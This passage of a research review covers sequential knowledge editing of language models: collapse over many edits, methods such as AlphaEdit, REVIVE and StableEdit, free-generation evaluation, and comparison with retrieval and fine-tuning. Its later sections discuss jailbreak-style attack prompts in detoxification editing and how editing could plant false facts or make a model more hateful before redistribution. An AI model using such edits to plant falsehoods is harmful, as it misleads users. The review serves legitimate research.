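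| Edits | Success | Rephrasings | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The model forgot some edits but showed little sign of collapse. Its weights kept growing, but more and more slowly. The norm of the layer that grew most rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

Liu and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated prompts for which the edited model's top prediction is the "original" answer. This seems to be the true answer listed in the dataset, which the model seldom ranks first even before editing. If it were the unedited model's own answer, a method that left the model's behavior on those prompts alone would score 100%, but GRACE, which is designed to do that, scored 21.6% in their tests on Llama 3 8B. The low locality scores therefore do not mean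 that editing changed about 90% of unrelated answers. The decline from 11.3% to 8.8% is still a loss of more than a fifth of the score. Liu and colleagues give no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B, so the damage from the first 1,000 edits is unknown.

They also compared batch-equivalent editing with methods that store edits separately, using 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. A batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit reproduced 92.5% of the edits and 71.4% of the rephrasings. GRACE reproduced 100% and 13.8%, WISE 97.2% and 22.5%, and MEMOIR 78.1% and 40.2%. If these figures hold up, rewriting the original weights generalizes best even over long sequences, though its locality is slightly lower than GRACE's (20.8% against 21.6%).

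The guarantee of batch equivalence covers edits to a single layer, or to several layers that each have an independent objective, which is how Liu and colleagues ran their main tests. It does not cover the original MEMIT, in which a change to one layer alters the keys and residuals of the next. When they applied their update to this version on Qwen3-8B, success after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 89.7%, against 92.1% for a true batch. Success rose to 93.8% when they computed the targets on the edited model instead, so the fixed targets that the proof requires are apparently not needed for good results.

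Rounding errors matter too. The implementation that needs the least computation updates both the inverse matrix and the weights step by step. It made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in about 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but its success rate on Qwen3-8B was only 81.2%. Matching the batch result of 91.3% required recomputing the weights from the original matrix after every edit. This needs only running sums over the edits, so memory use does not grow as edits accumulate.

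Matching a batch is also the wrong goal when a fact changes twice. Suppose one edit names a new chief executive and a later edit names that person's successor. The two edits have the same key but different targets, so the least-squares solution is pulled toward the average of the two targets. A practical system would have to subtract the outdated edit from the running sums before adding its replacement.

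### Keeping edits away from important directions

AlphaEdit, introduced by Fang, Jiang and colleagues in 2024, turns MEMIT's protection of old keys into a hard rule. It looks for directions of the key space that a sample of old keys does not use, known as the null space, and removes every other part of the update. If P is the matrix that keeps only those directions, then PK₀ = 0, and the edited weights satisfy

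(W₀ + ΔP)K₀ = W₀K₀.

The old keys in the sample therefore return exactly what they did before. Suppose the old keys in the small example used only the first direction. An editor could then change the weights from [1 0] to [1 2]. The first edit's key would return the full 3, and the old key (1, 0) would still return 1. But the second edit's key, (0, 1), would now return 2 instead of 0.89, even further from its target of 0. Restricting edits to the null space protects old knowledge, but the edits can still interfere with each other because they share that space. For long sequences, AlphaEdit therefore also adds the keys of earlier edits to its statistics.

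In the single-edit tests by Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, but it too had failed by 2,000 edits. Their batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit still worked after 10,000 edits, so the null-space rule itself is unlikely to have caused the failure.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, look for what needs protection in the weights instead of in a sample of keys. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

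W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part multiplies the input's component along a direction v by σ and outputs the result along a direction u. The dominant parts are those with the largest σ. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B from only the dominant parts, whose σ values made up 5% of the total, the model kept about 63% of its performance on a set of language-understanding tasks. Random changes of equal size reduced performance on these tasks far more when they affected dominant input directions than when they affected minor ones.

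They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Performance deteriorated quickly after round 10, and by round 20 the dominant direction they tracked was almost perpendicular to its original orientation. However, their overall measure of the dominant parts fell sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing, which leaves some doubt about the cause.

A stronger test is to protect those parts and see whether the model still works. Their method for this, REVIVE, takes the update from any weight-editing method and expresses it in terms of the original matrix's u and v directions. It deletes every component that involves a dominant direction on either side, then applies the rest.

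After 10,000 zsRE edits in rounds of 100, Llama 3 8B reproduced 0.08% of the edits with MEMIT alone and 83% with MEMIT and REVIVE. With AlphaEdit alone, the model's general abilities collapsed after 8,000 edits, whereas models edited with REVIVE added kept about 86% of their original performance on average after 10,000. In one layer of GPT-J, MEMIT alone raised the weight norm from 106 to 20,947, while MEMIT with REVIVE raised it to 163.

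REVIVE protects related facts less well. On CounterFact, the unedited Llama 3 8B scored 90% on neighbors, which are facts about similar subjects. After 10,000 edits it scored 48% with MEMIT and 62% with MEMIT plus REVIVE, so preventing collapse still leaves much of the damage to these facts. An editor can also score well on neighbors by failing to make its edits. NSE, another sequential method, scored 86% on neighbors but reproduced only 78% of its edits by CounterFact's lenient standard. Adding REVIVE raised the share of edits reproduced to 99% but lowered the neighbor score to 66%.

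Liu and colleagues are skeptical of methods that filter finished updates. They tested four such methods, not including REVIVE, on a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits, and each postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits. According to their analysis, a filter cannot improve the worst-case growth rate of the method it is added to. That should apply to REVIVE too, since deleting components never makes an update larger. But the worst case may not occur, and the weights barely grew in Zhang and colleagues' test. Neither team tried REVIVE with single edits, which would be a harder test.

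### Normalizing the gradients

For each edit, UltraEdit and RLEdit record the hidden state that enters a matrix and the gradient at its output, which gives the direction in which the output should change. They then standardize each component of both vectors by subtracting its running mean over all edits so far and dividing by its running standard deviation. UltraEdit computes the weight change directly from the result by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large changes. RLEdit first passes the result through a second network, trained by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of edits.

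Subtracting the mean matters because gradients from different edits partly point the same way. Suppose 200 updates each contain a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are all perpendicular to each other. The shared parts add up to a change of length 200, but the individual parts to only √200, or about 14. Removing the shared part therefore removes most of the drift. Ma and colleagues found that successive updates to GPT-J were nearly perpendicular with normalization but not without it.

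Ma and colleagues also found that early edits help later ones. They made 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 200 steps. Edits in the second half succeeded more often when they followed the first half than when editing began at the midpoint. If each edit simply used up some of the model's capacity, the opposite should happen. They attribute the result to early edits improving the estimates of the running mean and spread, which makes later updates better calibrated.

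StableEdit extends UltraEdit with a warm-up of 2,000 edits and a fuller normalization that also accounts for correlations between components. The content of the warm-up edits seems to matter little. Replacing them with medical facts unrelated to the test set changed scores on Mistral 7B by only 0.43 points on average.

The next table shows their results after 20,000 zsRE edits, made 100 at a time. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and specificity in percent.

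| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37, 36, 39 | 44, 44, 48 |
| MEMIT | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86, 81, 26 | 0, 0, 0 |
| RLEdit | 91, 90, 41 | 72, 68, 31 |
| UltraEdit | 90, 87, 50 | 85, 81, 47 |
| StableEdit | 91, 88, 48 | 87, 83, 50 |

StableEdit also kept working over much longer sequences of edits. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, Llama 3 8B still reproduced 72% of them, compared with 81% after 17,000. Ma and colleagues also tracked the model's performance on general language tasks for up to 30,000 edits, and it stayed close to its original level.

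Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. On Llama 3 8B, UltraEdit and StableEdit raised accuracy on unrelated questions well above the unedited model's. The edits may have taught the model how to answer questions of this type, which could hide losses of particular facts. Ma and colleagues also say that StableEdit collapsed without normalization, but in their test on Mistral 7B, the scores without it were almost identical to the unedited model's (39.13% reliability, against 39.14%). The edits had failed to take effect, so this test does not show that normalization prevents damage.

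The number of edits per step also makes a large difference. Making 20,000 edits at 100 per step changes the weights only 200 times, whereas making 10,000 edits one at a time changes them 10,000 times. In Ma and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B edited with RLEdit reproduced 91% of the zsRE edits. When Liu and colleagues used RLEdit to make single edits to the same model, it reproduced 94% after 300 edits and none after 6,000. They did not test UltraEdit or StableEdit, so it is unclear whether either would still work after thousands of single edits.

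## How well does editing correct a model's errors and behavior in practice?

Researchers usually test an edited model with teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct preceding tokens at each step instead of the tokens it has produced itself. Suppose an edit should make a model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, and that each of his names is one token. Without teacher forcing, the model might answer "Albert Einstein". With it, the model gets the first token wrong, but the tester then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. The usual score is the share of matching tokens, so this failed edit scores two thirds.

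The tester also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have generated next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. In one, the edited model repeated Röntgen's full name over and over. In another, the answer began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. A typical edit teaches the model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. They edited the model only on questions it had first answered wrongly. Their stricter test adds task instructions to the prompt and lets the model write until it ends a sentence, a line or the text. A second language model then judges the answer. The table gives the percentage of successful edits to Llama-2-7b-chat.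 FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and the ROME results are for the corrected version of that method.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, free generation | 1,000 edits, usual test | 1,000 edits, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 97.3 | 53.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 80.2 | 19.5 |
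| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 37.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 96.8 | 38.5 | 38.6 | 12.4 |

When Yang and colleagues switched to free generation, the average score for single edits across three models also fell from about 96% to 44% on zsRE and from about 97% to 56% on CounterFact. The new questions are therefore not the main reason for the low scores.

After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits, the editing methods averaged 9.3% across the three models. Most of that came from FT-M, which averaged 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. But FT-M also severely damaged behavior that the edits should have left unchanged. On Llama 2, it scored only 7% on locality under free generation, compared with 18% for WISE and 100% for GRACE.

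### Why GRACE and WISE fell furthest

Yang and colleagues attribute the large drops for GRACE and WISE mainly to what the edited models wrote after the correct answer. Their experiments support this for WISE but suggest a different main cause for GRACE. They made single edits to Llama 3 8B and changed one part of the test at a time. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to the test | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
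|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual test) | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

WISE lost the most when the model had to end its answer on its own. GRACE had already failed by then, probably because adding instructions moved the prompt's hidden state outside the radius of the stored key, so the edit did not take effect. The remaining 41% may be mostly partial credit, since even an unedited model can guess some tokens of an answer under teacher forcing.

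GRACE's failure is more serious than WISE's because it is harder to work around. Real prompts include instructions and earlier conversation that nobody can predict when making the edit. A developer might fix some of WISE's answers by training the model to stop or by trimming its output, though trimming requires knowing where the right answer ends.

GRACE's sequential scores need to be read with some caution. It kept only 37% of the 1,000 edits even under the usual test, but Wang and colleagues had measured 93% on the same type of model with zsRE. Differences in settings or implementation may explain part of this gap.

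In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) tested two later editors, AlphaEdit and their own GLIME, with free generation. For each edit, GLIME trains the model on the new answer, a few earlier edits, and general examples that pair a better response with a worse one. It also removes the parts of each update that would interfere most with earlier edits.

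Another study edited Llama 3.1 8B one fact at a time with MQuAKE, a dataset that also tests questions combining several facts. Reliability fell when the model generated freely instead of with teacher forcing, from 94% to 83% for GLIME, 91% to 60% for AlphaEdit, 48% to 19% for WISE and 31% to 3.5% for GRACE. Newer methods can therefore do much better under realistic conditions than those Yang and colleagues tested. But the gap between teacher forcing and free generation remains. On zsRE, GLIME's reliability on a Qwen2.5 model fell from 95% to 42%. Neither study included MEMOIR, UltraEdit, StableEdit or batch-equivalent editing.

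### Editing compared with retrieval and fine-tuning

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared several alternatives to editing for keeping a model up to date. It tested them on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 questions about real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. An automated program compares successive snapshots of the database and uses a language model to turn new and changed facts into questions. The first version covers February to July 2024 in eight intervals, and the program can keep adding more.

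Besides simple rephrasings, WikiBigEdit includes questions written in the voice of a persona, such as a pirate or a world-weary detective, and questions that require combining two updated facts. For example, answering "Which company makes the product that podcasts were named after?" requires knowing that the podcast was named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. To test locality, it includes questions about similar facts that should stay the same.

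Thede and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT collapsed within about 250 sequential edits to Llama 2 7B. WISE matched retrieval for fewer than 500 edits, then declined, and by about 10,000 edits it was no better than the unedited model. MEMIT avoided collapse when it made 10,000 edits in one batch, but the edited model was still less accurate on those facts than the unedited one.

The retrieval system stores every updated question with its answer. For each query, it finds the two most similar stored questions and places them, with their answers, before the query. The fine-tuning system uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A variant merges the newly trained weights into the model after each interval, giving them a quarter of the total weight. The table shows accuracy on Llama 3 8B, averaged over the eight intervals.

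| Method | Updated facts | Rephrasings | Personas | Two-fact questions | Similar unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

Retrieval's 99.2% is unsurprising, since the exact question and answer are in its store. Its scores on rephrasings and personas are better evidence of how well it works. Its main drawback is speed, as a pass through the model took about twice as long by the end of the sequence. LoRA added almost nothing to the running time, so Thede and colleagues recommend it with merging when the time per query is fixed. Without merging, LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then performed worse.

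Retrieval also got worse at rephrased questions about older facts as the store filled with similar entries. It did poorly on questions that required two facts because such questions do not name the entity that links the facts. The system found both facts for only 10% of these questions, and even then the models rarely combined them.

The accuracy figures probably include partial credit, because the unedited models scored between 41% and 50% even though Thede and colleagues list 82% of the questions as unsolved by the models they studied. Accuracy on unchanged facts also rose, so some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the questions.

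Thomas Hartvigsen, the first author of *Aging with GRACE*, is also an author of this study, so its criticism of editing comes partly from someone who helped develop an editing method. However, the study did not test GRACE, and it predates the editors designed for much longer sequences of edits. StableEdit later scored 72% after 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, which suggests that editing may now match fine-tuning at this scale, although the two studies used different procedures. Editing still scores well below retrieval on the exact questions.

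### Correcting invented biographies and court topics

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to correct errors longer than a name or a date. They took false sentences from 238 biographical texts written by GPT-3 and edited GPT-2 XL to predict sentences from Wikipedia in their place. They measured success by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better and equals 1 when it predicts every token with certainty. GRACE reduced perplexity on the replacement sentences from 132.7 to 7.1, compared with 28.1 for fine-tuning and 103.8 for ROME. On sentences that were already accurate, GRACE raised perplexity slightly, from 8.7 to 10.0.

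Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of test with up to 600 edits to Llama 2 7B. The model's perplexity on the replacement sentences fell from 27.4 to 3.1 with WISE, 9.3 with GRACE and 13.5 with MEMIT in a single batch, but rose to 107.6 when MEMIT made the edits in sequence. WISE may have done better than GRACE because a trained weight matrix can store more about a long sentence than GRACE's single vector can.

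These results are weaker evidence of correction than they appear. Perplexity is a teacher-forced measure, because it scores each token given the correct text before it. A model can have low perplexity on a true sentence and still write a false one when it generates text without that correct context. The tests also covered only the sentences used as edits, so they do not show whether the model became less likely to invent facts about other people, or even other facts about the same person.

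The court-document experiment comes closer to testing whether editing can correct a general behavior. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained their Supreme Court classifier on cases from 1946 to 1982, then edited it on later cases that followed different rules. They also added some realistic label changes. The unedited classifier got 55% of 931 later cases right, which implies about 419 errors. GRACE needed only 381 edits, so some edits probably prevented errors on subsequent cases.

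The classifier gives a single label, so teacher forcing and cut-off answers cannot inflate its score. But GRACE only accumulated examples of cases where the new rules applied, without learning the rules themselves.

### Editing against toxic output

A request such as "How can I hack an ATM?" doesn't have a subject and an answer in the way a factual edit does, because the goal is to make the model refuse a whole class of harmful requests. People can also wrap the request in an attack prompt, which is text meant to get around the model's usual refusal.

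DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) is a 2024 editing method designed to reduce unsafe responses. It compares the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe text to find where they differ, then changes the weights there to make a safe response more likely while limiting the effect on other behavior. MEMIT, by contrast, makes its edits at the last token of a named subject. DINM's developers reported that an edit against one attack could also protect a model from others.

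*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether such results hold up by applying DINM and FT-M to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main test set had 100 attacks, translated from English into eight other languages.

Dong and colleagues found that a model can appear safe because it has stopped producing meaningful text, which they call pseudo-detoxification. One edited model answered with "Car. Car. Car. Car", which a safety classifier labels harmless. In a test with 50 attacks, the editing method DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2 7B showed no noticeable problem. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers.

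Qwen2 7B was a favorable case for DINM. Before editing, the model gave unsafe answers to 84 of the 100 English attacks. When Dong and colleagues edited it against each attack separately, DINM reduced this to 7 and FT-M to 31. DINM's English edits also reduced unsafe answers in Chinese from 86 to 3. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic judgments at least 95% of the time. On most of the other models, DINM's English edits transferred poorly to other languages, and its edits within a language were often weakest in Bengali and Hindi.

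The results were much worse when the edits accumulated. Dong and colleagues made ten edits in a row to each model and tested all ten attacks after each edit. The number of failures, meaning unsafe or repetitive answers, fell steadily only for Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B became highly repetitive, while Ministral 8B gave more unsafe answers. Even Qwen2 7B got worse after more than eight edits. They used only one random order of edits, so another order might work better, but a practical method can't depend on finding a good order.

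Ten edits is far fewer than the thousands of facts that recent factual editors can handle. One likely reason is that each safety edit is meant to change how the model responds to many possible prompts, so the edits overlap far more than unrelated facts do. The failure count may also make the results look better than they are, because a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would have no failures by this measure.

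### Consequences, reversibility and misuse

People usually expect a changed fact to change related answers too. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, a model learns that the latest pandemic in the United States is COVID instead of swine flu, but GRACE would not update its answer about the second-to-last pandemic. In Jung and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B, GLIME correctly answered 18% of the questions that required combining facts, compared with 8% for AlphaEdit and 3% for WISE. GLIME scored higher, at 63%, on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts themselves.

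Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, studied a possible cause of edits failing to carry over to related facts, using small transformers trained on invented facts. If a model knows where Ana works and which city each employer is in, an edit that changes her employer should also change the model's answer about the city where she works. In an ordinary transformer, successful edits carried over to such two-step questions in 0% to 3% of cases. When the model had a shared memory that several layers could read, the rate was 71% to 96%. Niu concludes that an edit spreads when later steps of the computation reread the place where it was written. The experiment was deliberately simple, and Niu does not claim that the result extends to models trained on natural language.

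Retrieval has similar trouble updating the consequences of a changed fact, as its small gain on WikiBigEdit's two-fact questions shows. The problem is therefore a reason to expect less from editing, but not a strong reason to prefer retrieval.

Editing is best suited to a few urgent, narrow corrections between larger updates, one of the uses Hartvigsen and colleagues propose for GRACE. In Jung and colleagues' tests, a single edit to a model of about 8 billion parameters took 6 seconds with GRACE, 9 with GLIME and 28 with MEMIT. Adding a record to a retrieval store is even simpler because it needs no training, but the model must then process a longer prompt for every later query.

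GRACE's codebook also makes corrections easier to audit. Its developers could track which new questions fell within each key's radius, and so find entries that affected too many or too few questions. Deleting an entry undoes an edit, but it also removes any other edits with the same answer that share the entry. Deletion does not by itself restore a neighboring radius that an earlier split reduced. Individual edits in WISE are harder to reverse because many share the same side memory. A retrieval store keeps each correction as a separate, readable record.

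Editing can also do harm. Each CounterFact edit inserts a false statement, so the benchmark also measures how well a method plants falsehoods. An attacker may need only one or two false edits, and the methods that collapse over long sequences of edits work far better at that scale. Single edits with ROME and MEMIT succeeded more than half the time on Llama 2 when the model generated text freely. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use any editor, including GRACE, to make a model more hateful.

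One argument for GRACE is that it leaves a codebook that others can inspect, whereas changes to a model's weights are hard to trace. The codebook helps an organization check its own edits, but it offers little protection against someone who alters an openly available model and redistributes it, since that person can choose a method that leaves no such record.
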